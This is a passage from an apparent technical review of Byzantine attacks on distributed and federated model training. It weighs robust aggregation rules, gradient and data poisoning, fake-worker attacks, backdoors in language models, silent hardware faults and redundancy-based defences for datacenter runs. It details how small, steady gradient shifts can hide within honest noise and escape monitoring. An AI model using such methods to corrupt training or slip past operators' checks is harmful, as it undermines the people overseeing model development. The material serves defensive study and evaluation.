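| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. For FEMNIST, the results section instead reports a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and only 2 from the gradient attack.

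With a robust rule, no attack at these shares of Byzantine workers lowered accuracy by more than about one point. MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding did equally well. Norm bounding shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length and then takes a plain average, so it works like centred clipping with the centre fixed at zero and needs hardly more computation than averaging. Even with 1% of workers Byzantine, most accuracy losses stayed below one point. In a test for slow damage, which ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of workers Byzantine, the strongest gradient attacks did not affect MultiKrum or the trimmed mean and lowered accuracy under norm bounding by less than 5%.

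Data poisoning was even easier to stop. The attacks in the table used 20,000 to 50,000 false examples per worker, while a typical honest worker had 20 to 50. When the server limited each worker to 100 times the average amount of data, poisoning by up to 1% of workers had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with plain averaging.

### What the result for plain averaging depends on

Shejwalkar and colleagues say their findings contradict the belief that one Byzantine worker can stop a plain average from converging. They also report that the gradient attack prevents any further learning once the server selects a single such worker. Both can be true because the server rarely selects one. In the FEMNIST simulation, 0.01% of workers are Byzantine and the server samples 50 workers per round, so it selects a Byzantine worker in about 0.5% of rounds, or two or three of the 500 training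 rounds.

The paper reports the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so a run that went well until the attacker's first turn and then collapsed would still get a good score. An operator who kept old copies of the model could recover the version from before the collapse, but training with a plain average did not withstand the attack.

The sample size matters for the same reason. According to the paper, real systems may sample up to 5,000 workers per round. If 0.01% of workers were attackers, about 39% of rounds that size would include at least one, and a plain average would be unlikely to withstand the attack. The CIFAR-10 figure is also only a rough guide, since 0.01% of 1,000 workers is a tenth of one worker.

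The evidence for robust rules is stronger. A larger sample contains more Byzantine workers but also more honest ones, and the share the rule has to tolerate stays the same.

The conclusion also covers only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. They also warn that an untargeted attack that lowers accuracy from 85% to about 80% could matter commercially and still go unnoticed.

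Their argument is different for federated learning among organisations such as banks and hospitals, where there may be only 50 workers, so a single one is 2% of the total. They tested only data poisoning there, and found it had no effect even under plain averaging. They dismiss gradient attacks because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software. Those safeguards make an attack less likely, but they aren't evidence of how much harm one would do.

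### Attacks at lower shares

Xie and colleagues challenge the cost estimate with PoisonedFL, the attack that always pushes in one fixed random direction. They point out that its attacker does not have to break into anyone's phone, because a laptop can run software that imitates many Android phones. These fake workers need no genuine data. Shejwalkar and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They assume that a production system can keep out fake accounts, and say that a company that cannot should fix that first.

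Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake workers on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 20% of the number of genuine ones, and 5% was enough to defeat every defence they tested except MultiKrum and FLAME. On a different dataset, they varied the fraction of workers sampled in each round from 1% to 100%, which made almost no difference. Sampling therefore does not protect a robust rule if the overall share of fake workers is high enough.

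These results weaken the claim that attacks are harmless at any plausible share of malicious workers, but they do not refute it at the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Five per cent is 500 times their limit for gradient attacks, and the lowest share PoisonedFL tests is 100 times that limit. The disagreement is mostly about how easily an attacker can enrol fake workers, which depends on the system's registration checks.

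The same experiments partly support the sceptics. "A Little Is Enough" had no visible effect on CIFAR-10 under MultiKrum, even though a sixth of the workers were fake and the attacker saw every honest update. The error was 34.6% with the attack and 34.8% without it. The original formula would give a z of only about 0.2 at this share of fake workers, which may explain the failure. In the same setting, Min-max raised the error to 45% and PoisonedFL raised it to 90%.

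### Does an attacker need to control the gradient?

A gradient attack is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because an attacker who can send any gradient can send the one that poisoned data would produce (*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, 2024). Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that data, by contrast, cannot produce every gradient. Their example is the function max(x, y), whose derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can make it 50.

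Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, replied that in some settings data poisoning can do as much harm. They study personalised federated learning, in which each worker i has its own model θᵢ and all of them share a global model w. Training minimises

(sum of the workers' losses on their own data) + λ · (‖w − θ₁‖² + … + ‖w − θₙ‖²)

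where λ sets how strongly the local models and the global model pull on each other. They prove that if a gradient attack can make the global model settle on some target, then a suitable dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof works backwards from the gradient to the data:

1. The attacker finds the constant vector g on which the gradient attack settles.
2. The attacker works out which local model would produce g honestly. With the penalty above, it is target − g/(2λ).
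3. The attacker makes up examples, labels them with that model's answers, and supplies enough of them for training to reproduce the model.

Suppose ten honest workers have so much data that their one-parameter models stay at 1, and the attacker wants the global model to be −1. The squared penalty makes the global model the average of all eleven local models, so the attacker's own model must be −21, because (10 − 21)/11 = −1. The same calculation applies when corrupting a plain average, but here the attacker gets the −21 by supplying examples labelled by a model with that parameter.

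Such an attacker is hard to accuse because it can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it computed every gradient correctly. If the task has no agreed right answer, such as deciding which posts are hateful, the attacker can also claim that the labels are its honest opinion.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a simple linear classifier. Ten honest workers had 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 made-up images, but their pixel values were outside the valid range. A version with valid pixels needed far more images.

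The successful attack also targeted a form of averaging. The researchers' gradient attack failed when they replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance, a change that makes the global model behave more like a geometric median. The equivalence means that data poisoning can match whatever a gradient attack achieves against a given rule, but it does not make a good rule easier to beat.

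The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it requires a convex loss, a constant learning rate and a gradient attack that converges. Training on enough consistent data must also lead to one particular model, which is true of linear and logistic regression but generally not of deep networks. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer changes a network's parameters but not its outputs, so the outputs can't determine the parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply their result to deep networks only when every layer but the last is fixed. Even then, the attacker must be able to create an input that produces chosen activations in the second-to-last layer.

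*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) extended the idea to whole neural networks in experiments. The method starts from a malicious gradient and searches for data points that would produce a similar one. It does this with gradient inversion, which others had developed to reconstruct private training examples from a gradient. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a network to random guessing.

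This is far more damage than the wrong labels did in the 2022 tests, but the attackers have different access to the model. Inverting a gradient requires knowledge of the model during training, because the gradient depends on the current parameters. The data poisoner that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic chooses its data once, before training starts, and never sees the model. Together, the two results suggest that an attacker who can watch the model and keep supplying new data doesn't need full control of the gradient, and that data poisoning is much weaker without such access.

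Bareilles and colleagues cite recent work in which poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples. If that holds in general, the share of the data that an attacker must corrupt shrinks as training sets grow. That share may therefore be the wrong measure for language models.

### Tests on language models

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of Byzantine attacks on federated language models. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 (about 0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (about 1.2 billion) to sort news articles into four topics (AG News) and questions into ten (Yahoo! Answers). Two of the seven workers (29%) were Byzantine. The workers used low-rank adaptation, so they trained only small added matrices.

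The Byzantine workers tried to make the combined model as wrong as possible while keeping their own weights within a set distance of the current global model. They could see the global model but not the honest workers' data. The researchers compared MultiKrum with three other defences:

- **FoolsGold** reduces the influence of workers whose past updates are suspiciously similar.
- **FLTrust** compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset.
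- **HMP-GAE**, the researchers' own method, trains a small neural network on the server to learn how groups of updates resemble one another, and reduces the weight of those that do not fit or that change oddly between rounds.

The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over 50 rounds:

| Defence | AG News, Qwen | AG News, Llama | Yahoo! Answers, Qwen | Yahoo! Answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
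| MultiKrum | 85.7% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| FLTrust | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| FoolsGold | 88.0% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| HMP-GAE | 89.0% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% |

None of the models collapsed to the accuracy of guessing, which is 25% on AG News and 10% on Yahoo! Answers. The comparison ranks the defences, but it has no run without an attack and none with plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much damage the attack did or whether a defence was needed.

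The weights each defence gave individual workers are more informative. On AG News, HMP-GAE cut the weights of both Byzantine workers to almost zero and kept them there. MultiKrum, which averaged five of the seven updates, sometimes included Byzantine ones at full weight. FoolsGold excluded both Byzantine workers but also excluded an honest one for most of the run. Li and colleagues tested only one type of attack, which was not designed to evade HMP-GAE, and earlier defences also did well until they faced attacks designed to evade them.

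The experiment was far smaller than pretraining a frontier model. It ran on one workstation with a single GPU, and the models learned to sort text into a few topics. AG News has 120,000 training articles, whereas Qwen-2.5 had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens. An attack that disrupts a small adjustment to a pretrained model may behave quite differently during pretraining, when every weight is still changing.

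There is no published test of a coordinate-by-coordinate attack such as "A Little Is Enough" on a data-parallel pretraining run of frontier size. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models in their watermarking experiments, and Malinovsky and colleagues used a tiny language model. Researchers have tested attacks on pretraining with pipeline parallelism, but in that setup each machine holds different layers of the model, so a robust rule has no comparable gradients to combine.

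### What changes the results most

The share of Byzantine workers seems to matter most. If honest values are normally distributed, Byzantine workers can shift a median by about 0.32σ when they are 20% of the workers, but by only about 0.001σ at 0.1%. On a bowl-shaped loss, the lasting damage depends on the square of the shift, so it is about 65,000 times greater at 20%. This largely explains how the 2021 and 2022 papers, which share two authors, could reach such different conclusions. Krum is the exception, because a single well-informed attacker can be enough.

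Differences between workers' data can greatly reduce a rule's accuracy even without an attacker. In the CIFAR-10 set-up of Shejwalkar and colleagues, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy with no attack, compared with 86.6% for both plain averaging and the trimmed mean. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a more uneven split, in which a worker might have images of only a few classes. Krum's accuracy averaged 26% to 28% under the attacks in that paper, worse than a simple median's.

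SpectralKrum, the method Tripathi and colleagues propose, applies Krum only along the main directions in which the model has recently moved, and rejects updates that stray too far from those directions. It helped against attacks that were detectable from the geometry of the updates. It gave no consistent advantage against wrong labels, or against an attack that they call min-max but that uses the formula from "A Little Is Enough".

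Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that when honest workers want different models, no rule can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between two of them, even if the attacker can only supply data. But not every attack needs uneven data. Xie and colleagues found that older attacks did less harm when all workers drew data from the same source, while PoisonedFL was equally damaging at every level of unevenness.

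The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the aggregation rule. In Özfatura and colleagues' tests, worker momentum provided most of the protection against "A Little Is Enough". Most of these experiments used ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, so they provide little evidence about the adaptive optimisers common for language models.

Batch size should also have a large effect, because bigger batches reduce the noise that hides an attack. This matters especially for large runs, but direct evidence is scarce. Shejwalkar and colleagues used batches of only 8 or 10 examples and did not report results for larger ones. They did vary the amount of data each honest worker held, and found no clear effect on the attacks.

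How much the attacker's knowledge matters depends on the share of workers it controls. Ten Byzantine workers out of 50 could usually estimate the honest gradients well enough from their own data. Fake workers have no genuine data to estimate from, so Xie and colleagues let them reconstruct artificial training images from the changing global model. With these images, Fang and colleagues' attack on the median left the MNIST error at 4.7%, the same as without an attack, compared with 8.4% when the attacker saw every honest update. An attacker with one genuine worker in 10,000 is somewhere in between. It has some real data, but only one worker's, and it also has less influence on the result than ten workers out of 50.

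## Which of these results carry over to a datacenter training run?

Most published attacks evade a robust aggregation rule by making only small changes. A datacenter run normally has no such rule, and its operator owns the machines, chooses the data and installs the code. Each assumption behind the attacks therefore needs to be checked separately.

### There is usually no robust rule to evade

Datacenter training runs normally take a plain average of the workers' gradients, so findings about how Krum selects a malicious gradient, or how far Byzantine workers can shift a median, don't apply to them. The finding that a single worker can set a plain average to anything does apply, as does the finding that small biases accumulate, since no step of an ordinary run filters them out.

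In a datacenter training run, monitoring rather than filtering limits what an intruder can do. Operators watch the loss and the length of the averaged gradient. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that a hardware fault made both jump in a run on about 10,000 GPUs at ByteDance.

However, the length of the average is a weak check on any one worker. Suppose one of 1,024 workers sends a vector ten times as long as anyone else's gradient, at right angles to the honest average. Averaging divides that vector by 1,024 but divides the honest noise by only 32, because independent errors don't fully cancel, so the average becomes at most about 5% longer. The same worker would stand out immediately in a log of each worker's own gradient length.

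Such a log would take little extra work. To calculate the noise scale, Aach and colleagues needed the lengths of one device's gradient and of the average gradient. They collected both with a small addition to PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and say that data-parallel training provides these measurements with no overhead.

Whole gradients are too large to keep. For a model with a billion parameters and two bytes per entry, 1,024 workers produce about two terabytes per step. But the random compression in RandEigen reduces each gradient to about 2,070 numbers, so the compressed gradients from all the workers would take up around 8 megabytes per step. If the operator used the same compression at every step, the compressed gradients could be summed over time just as full gradients can, which could reveal a steady drift.

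A corrupted machine might falsify its own record. The compressed records of all the workers should add up to the compressed all-reduce result, apart from rounding, so a mismatch would show that some record was false, but not which worker's.

### What the operator controls

In a datacenter, the operator can assign training data to workers at random. Honest workers' gradients then differ only through sampling, as most of the proofs require. This removes the lasting differences between workers' data, which hurt defences most in federated learning. SafeguardSGD and worker momentum therefore suit a datacenter better than they suit federated learning, for which many of the other defences were proposed.

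The operator also knows which machine is which. PoisonedFL needs hundreds of fake participants, and nobody can enrol a fake worker in a cluster with a fixed list of machines. Stable identities also make long records on each machine useful, though an operator who moves jobs between machines would have to attach each record to the physical machine rather than to its position in the run.

Control of the code gives less assurance than it seems to, because a corrupted machine need not run what the operator installed.

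Some features of a datacenter help the attacker. Every worker receives each update, so a corrupted worker always knows the current model. The gradient-inversion attack of Bouaziz and colleagues requires this knowledge, which many data poisoners lack. Because the data is divided randomly, the corrupted worker's own examples are also a fair sample of all the workers' data. Its gradient from a single step is too noisy to reveal the honest average, but it can estimate the spread in each coordinate over many steps. During all-reduce, a corrupted machine may also handle partial sums of other workers' gradients.

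All-reduce also brings back the Byzantine generals problem, in which machines must agree on a result even though some are faulty. A trusted parameter server solves this problem. Without one, a faulty machine might pass different results to different neighbours, and the copies of the model would then drift apart. Comparing checksums of the copies catches this. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that this check does not address an error that enters a gradient before the sum, because the aggregation spreads the error to every copy.

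### How many workers could one attacker corrupt?

Accidental faults affect very few machines at a time. Lei and colleagues found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would encounter a new faulty GPU about every 11 days. Google estimated a similar rate for its Gemini models, one corruption event every week or two, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). If operators remove faulty machines reasonably quickly, f is usually zero or one, a much smaller share of machines than the 5% to 48% in most attack experiments.

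An intruder who had to break into machines one by one would also control only a small share of them, but machines in a cluster tend to be alike, so whatever compromises one may compromise all. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarises a report by the security firm Eclypsium that lists operating systems, graphics drivers, firmware and management processors as places where tampering could alter a model. The report is about models in use, but training machines depend on the same layers.

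A tampered software update that reached most of the cluster would leave no honest majority, which every aggregation rule needs. Protection would then have to come from securing the software supply chain. The attack literature studies smaller shares of compromised workers, which could arise if the tampering affected only one hardware generation or one part of the cluster. A robust aggregation rule would be most useful in that case.

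### When one worker is hundreds of GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so a worker is often a group of GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each layer among several GPUs, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs. Each group holds one copy of the model and computes one gradient.

A single bad GPU can therefore affect a much larger share of the workers than its share of the hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs. If each copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, a number chosen for illustration, the run would have 128 workers. One bad GPU would then affect 0.8% of the workers, although it is 0.006% of the hardware.

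However, the bad GPU directly computes only its own slice of its worker's gradient. It influences the other slices through the values it passes to the rest of the group, so an attacker would find those slices harder to steer.

Splitting also complicates defence because no single GPU holds a whole gradient. The simplest robust rule would compare matching slices across the 128 copies and judge each slice separately. HiDRA exploits such separate decisions, though with 128 slices the combined error would be only about 11 times the error in one slice. The operator could avoid even that increase by summing each worker's scores across slices and making one decision per worker.

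### How batch size affects the room to hide

An attack that stays within the honest spread has more room when the spread is large compared with the gradient. The length of the noise in one worker's gradient, divided by the length of the true gradient, is

√(noise scale / tokens per worker)

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, measured this ratio over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier and compared it with the largest values that two robust rules permit. MultiKrum with 18 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, needs a ratio of about 0.08 or less, and even the largest batches, of 256 images, did not bring it that low. Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together, permits a larger ratio. Batches of 128 images were enough to meet its limit with one Byzantine worker, but batches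 of 256 were too small with five.

The same researchers then ran the "A Little Is Enough" attack against minimum-diameter averaging with 20 workers. It did clear damage only when more than 20% of the workers were Byzantine. With 8 Byzantine workers, accuracy fell from 67% to around 40%, and larger batches reduced the harm. Their noise measurements probably make the rules look more robust than they are, since gradients tend to become noisier relative to the signal later in training.

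For language models, recent measurements of the noise scale disagree. Aach and colleagues found values between half a million and a million tokens near the end of well-tuned runs, though a poorly chosen learning rate could change the result by nearly a factor of ten. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the noise scale with the critical batch size, the largest batch that does not make training less efficient per token, in open OLMo language models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower. A gap of only a hundredfold would put it at about 170,000 tokens, so a noise scale of one million is a cautious assumption for a defender.

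With that assumption and a total batch of 17 million tokens, the noise in the average is about a quarter as long as the true gradient, so each step has a clear signal, unlike in most of the small experiments. But how far one corrupted worker can alter its gradient without standing out depends on that worker's share of the batch, not on the total. If 1,024 workers divide the batch equally, each handles about 16,000 tokens, and the noise in its gradient is still 7.8 times as long as the true gradient. Dividing the same batch among more workers makes each worker's gradient noisier.

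An operator could reduce the noise by averaging workers' gradients in groups before applying a robust rule. With 32 groups of 32, the ratio for each group would fall from 7.8 to 1.4. However, ten corrupted workers, only 1% of the total, would spoil almost a third of the groups if each were in a different group.

### An illustration with 1,024 workers

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of any real run. Suppose 10 of 1,024 workers are corrupted, and each shifts every coordinate of its gradient by 1.5σ. All-reduce takes a plain average. The honest noise is normally distributed and independent from worker to worker and step to step. In each coordinate, the average moves by

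10 × 1.5σ / 1,024 ≈ 0.0146σ

while the standard error of the average, which is the size of its own random noise, is

σ / √1,024 ≈ 0.0313σ

The shift is therefore about 0.47 standard errors, too small to distinguish from noise in that coordinate of the average at a single step.

If the shift keeps the same direction, its ratio to the accumulated noise rises with the square root of the number of steps. But the same is true of the evidence against each corrupted worker, which starts from a higher value because averaging has not diluted it:

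| Steps | Shift of the average, compared with its accumulated noise | Shift of one corrupted worker, compared with that worker's accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 150 |

A defender with records of each worker is always ahead of one who sees only the average, by a factor of √n / f, here 3.2. With one corrupted worker the factor would be 32. With more than 32 corrupted workers, the shift would stand out in the average sooner than in any individual record. A defender without per-worker records has only the average (the middle column), which is hard to use because an unexplained drift in it looks the same as learning.

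A billion-parameter model with 1,024 workers has about a trillion worker-coordinate pairs to check. A defender who tested each pair separately would need a threshold of about 7.5 standard deviations to keep false alarms rare, and the corrupted workers would reach it after 25 steps. The defender could detect them much sooner by logging the length of each worker's gradient, which combines all the coordinates. If each corrupted worker adds the shift to its own honest gradient, the result is about 1.8 times as long as an honest gradient, which the defender would see at the first step. An attacker could avoid this by using a smaller shift, but the attack would then do less damage.

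The harm also depends on how the shift compares with the true gradient. The next table assumes a noise scale of one million tokens and the same ten corrupted workers:

| Total batch | Noise in one worker's gradient | Noise in the average | Shift of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 31 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 4 million tokens | 16 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 17 million tokens | 7.8 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

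(All lengths are multiples of the length of the true gradient.)

With the largest batch, the attack cannot reverse the update. Pushing exactly against the gradient would slow training by about 11%. A push in another direction could do lasting harm only if it accumulated across steps, and the calculation is least reliable for that case.

On a bowl-shaped loss, the drift eventually stops, so the shift does not keep growing for 10,000 steps. In directions where the loss is almost flat, the drift can last much longer, but it may also matter less. Real noise also differs from the assumptions. It contains occasional extreme values, especially in language tasks, and its coordinates vary together, so a billion of them give less evidence than a billion independent measurements would.

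The defender's column is also weak because it assumes that the same workers stay corrupted and that their records are truthful. An intruder who changed the direction of the push would leave less evidence in each worker's running sum, but the damage would also stop accumulating.

### Clipping and adaptive optimisers

Large runs modify the averaged gradient before applying it. Altenbernd and colleagues limited the gradient's length to 1.0 and used the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. They describe both as common practice.

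This kind of clipping shortens the averaged gradient if it is too long. It protects much less than centred clipping, which limits each worker's contribution before averaging. In Altenbernd and colleagues' runs, the gradient normally had a length of about 2 before clipping, and some faults raised that to as much as 10¹⁹. Clipping such a gradient to a length of 1 keeps the step small, but it shrinks the honest part by the same factor as the error, so the step is almost entirely error.

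AdamW also limits the effect of sudden errors. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. An enormous value enters both averages, so its size largely cancels out. With the settings in these experiments, a single bad value can move a parameter at that step by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate, whereas a steady honest gradient moves it by about the learning rate at every step.

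A small, steady bias is not treated this way. AdamW scales the bias relative to the noise in the average. In the 1,024-worker illustration, the shift of 0.47 standard errors therefore moves a parameter whose true gradient is close to zero by about 0.42 learning rates per step, always in the same direction, whatever the absolute size of the noise. Under ordinary gradient descent, a parameter with very small gradients would hardly move, but AdamW enlarges its steps, including the part that comes from the attack. Where the true gradient is much larger than the noise, the bias has little effect under either optimiser.

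AdamW's running averages track only the combined gradient, so they do not replace momentum kept separately for each worker. The lower bound for methods that keep no history for each worker therefore still applies.

### Silent data corruption as evidence

Silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error, is the closest documented case of a Byzantine worker in a large training run. Most of it goes unnoticed without special checks. Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected at ByteDance, only three caused a visible training failure.

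Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault. Faults occasionally made individual values inside the model wrong by enormous factors, but their effect on the whole gradient was small. In a 32-layer model built like the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the worst error at any step was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error stayed below 2%.

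If the worker's gradient is mostly noise, an error of 5.1% is about a thirtieth of the 1.5σ shift in the illustration. Each of these machines also trained a model alone. In a real run, averaging the worker's gradient with those of 1,023 healthy workers would shrink the error by a factor of 1,024.

During pretraining, the faulty machines had almost the same loss as the healthy one, but their weights gradually drifted away from the healthy machine's. Most drifted at similar rates, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the fault mainly triggers the drift and that the shape of the loss surface drives it. Different weights are therefore poor evidence of damage, since a harmless change might start the same process.

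The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models did as well as those trained on healthy hardware. On one task, however, a faulty machine made the loss spike near the end of training, and the finished model answered no questions correctly, while the model trained on the healthy machine answered 91% correctly. Two other machines caused spikes earlier in the same task, and those models recovered, so the timing of an error can matter as much as its size. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which used real faulty hardware too, also found that the harm depended strongly on how stable the training was.

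Altenbernd and colleagues controlled where and when faults occurred by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU. They used models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and ran the detailed sensitivity tests on the smallest. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably raised the loss. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, produced the extreme gradient lengths and nearly all the measurable increases in the loss, while faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, did little lasting harm. The researchers injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the results show which faults are dangerous but not how much harm to expect.

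In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.2 (one billion parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion) on six GPUs and injected 813 faults over about as many steps. When each fault corrupted ten values, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 4.0 for Llama and 5.4 for Qwen. This was an increase of only about 2%, because the models were at an early stage of training and their perplexity was over 200. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, training broke down completely.

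Their most relevant finding for small attacks comes from a separate test on models of 124 million and 135 million parameters. Faults in the queries and keys, which set how much weight each earlier word gets, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage of any faults in the forward pass. Faults in several other parts made the loss jump more, but the effect later faded. An operator who relies on loss spikes to detect faults would therefore miss the more harmful ones.

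Xia and colleagues' defence includes a check that compares a simple statistic from each worker with the median of the others. In the tests used to choose its sensitivity, the check caught 85% of faults affecting 100,000 values on Llama, but only 35% of those affecting ten values. On Qwen, it caught 67% and 15%. Comparing workers is therefore practical in data-parallel training, but this check detects large faults much better than small ones.

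### Why accidental faults do not bound an attack

Hardware faults can cause large errors, but nothing steers those errors in a harmful direction, whereas an attacker can repeatedly push the model in the same direction and coordinate several machines. Some faults are more regular than random noise. Lei and colleagues traced one fault, which produced errors at regular positions in the output, to a single unit inside a GPU. Even then, those positions would be the ones that matter most to the model only by chance.

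Faults are also intermittent. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance by repeatedly running the calculations that had exposed their defects. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved model. Six runs had loss spikes, at varying steps, and four had none. A malicious worker, by contrast, could interfere at every step if that served its purpose.

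An attacker can also adapt to the monitoring. Lei and colleagues' system warns operators when one worker's rounding discrepancies are far larger than the others', for example by a factor of a million. That threshold is suited to detecting broken hardware, but a worker that performed correct arithmetic on altered data, or ran altered code without arithmetic errors, would cause no such discrepancy.

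The samples are also selective. Ma and colleagues could study only machines that had failed a test, so their sample excludes any fault that no test detects. This matters because ordinary tests miss many defects. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight GPUs that had already corrupted training, and the diagnostics identified only two. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs.

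These studies are better evidence about whether an attack would be detected than about how much damage it would do. One of the machines in Ma and colleagues' study consistently disturbed the gradients, yet its loss curve matched the healthy machine's throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. If an attacker's changes were equally small, they would probably not show in the loss curve at first either. But an attacker could push every change in the same direction, and experiments with undirected faults cannot show how much harm that would eventually do.

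## Does checking the computation avoid the problem?

A robust aggregation rule can test only whether a gradient is plausible, given what the other workers sent. An operator who controls the data can check that the gradient is correct by recomputing it on another machine and comparing the results. This is possible because the gradient is fully determined, apart from rounding, once the parameters, batch, code and any random numbers are fixed.

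An attacker can't hide a change in gradient noise when workers' gradients are checked on the same examples, because honest workers would all send the same gradient. Baruch and colleagues' backdoor attack shifts gradients by 0.2σ, which is hard to detect among gradients from different batches but obvious when compared with the correct gradient for the same batch.

Karimireddy and colleagues consider methods that check the computation suitable where one operator fully controls the workers, as in a datacenter, but not for federated learning, where the server never sees the participants' data.

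### Three workers, one batch

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter, currently 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for one example is then (prediction − target) × input. The operator gives three workers the same batch of two examples:

| Input | Target | Prediction | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Three workers compute the average gradient for the same batch, and the correct value is 1.5. The two honest workers send 1.5 and the Byzantine worker sends 1.3. The server takes the majority value, 1.5, and can identify the worker that sent the wrong one. If the workers had used different batches, the honest gradients might have been 1.1 and 1.9, and 1.3 would have looked ordinary.

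With only two workers, the server could detect an error but not identify which worker made it. If up to f workers are Byzantine, f + 1 copies of a computation are enough to detect an error, because at least one comes from an honest worker, and 2f + 1 are enough to correct it, because the majority come from honest workers.

### DRACO

In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved that 2f + 1 copies is also the minimum for recovering the exact sum of the gradients at every step, however the workers encode their answers. With only 2f copies, the Byzantine workers could return as many copies of a false answer as there are of the true one.

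DRACO reaches this minimum in two ways. In the simpler version, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1. Every worker in a group computes the same gradients, and the server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the majority results. Even if all f Byzantine workers are in one group, the other f + 1 outvote them. In the other version, the server arranges the parts of the batch in a circle. Each worker computes the gradients for 2f + 1 neighbouring parts and sends a single combination of them. The server can work out from these combinations which workers sent errors.

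Either way, the trained model is identical to one trained without an attack. This holds even if different workers are Byzantine at every step, a strategy that defeats any defence that relies on workers' histories. Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound does not apply here because it assumes that each worker draws its own data.

The price depends on the number of Byzantine workers, not on their share. Protection against one bad worker in 1,024 triples the computation, and protection against ten multiplies it by 21. Chen and colleagues measured the time per step for ResNet-152, a large image-recognition network, with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine:

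| Method | Computing gradients | Whole step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 s | 30 s |
| DRACO (majority vote) | 20.8 s | 68 s |
| Geometric median | 1.7 s | 254 s |

DRACO looks practical here because communication took most of the time even with plain averaging. In a datacenter with fast connections, computation takes a larger share of each step, and few operators would accept an elevenfold increase in it.

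### Voting in small groups

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduces the extra computation by combining voting with robust aggregation. The server randomly assigns workers to small groups, often of three, and takes a vote in each. Byzantine workers still win the vote in a few groups, so the server then aggregates the winning gradients robustly in two stages, for example by averaging them in batches and taking the median of the averages.

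The table shows accuracy under "A Little Is Enough", with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, in groups of three:

| Rule | CIFAR-10: rule alone | CIFAR-10: with DETOX | CIFAR-100: rule alone | CIFAR-100: with DETOX |
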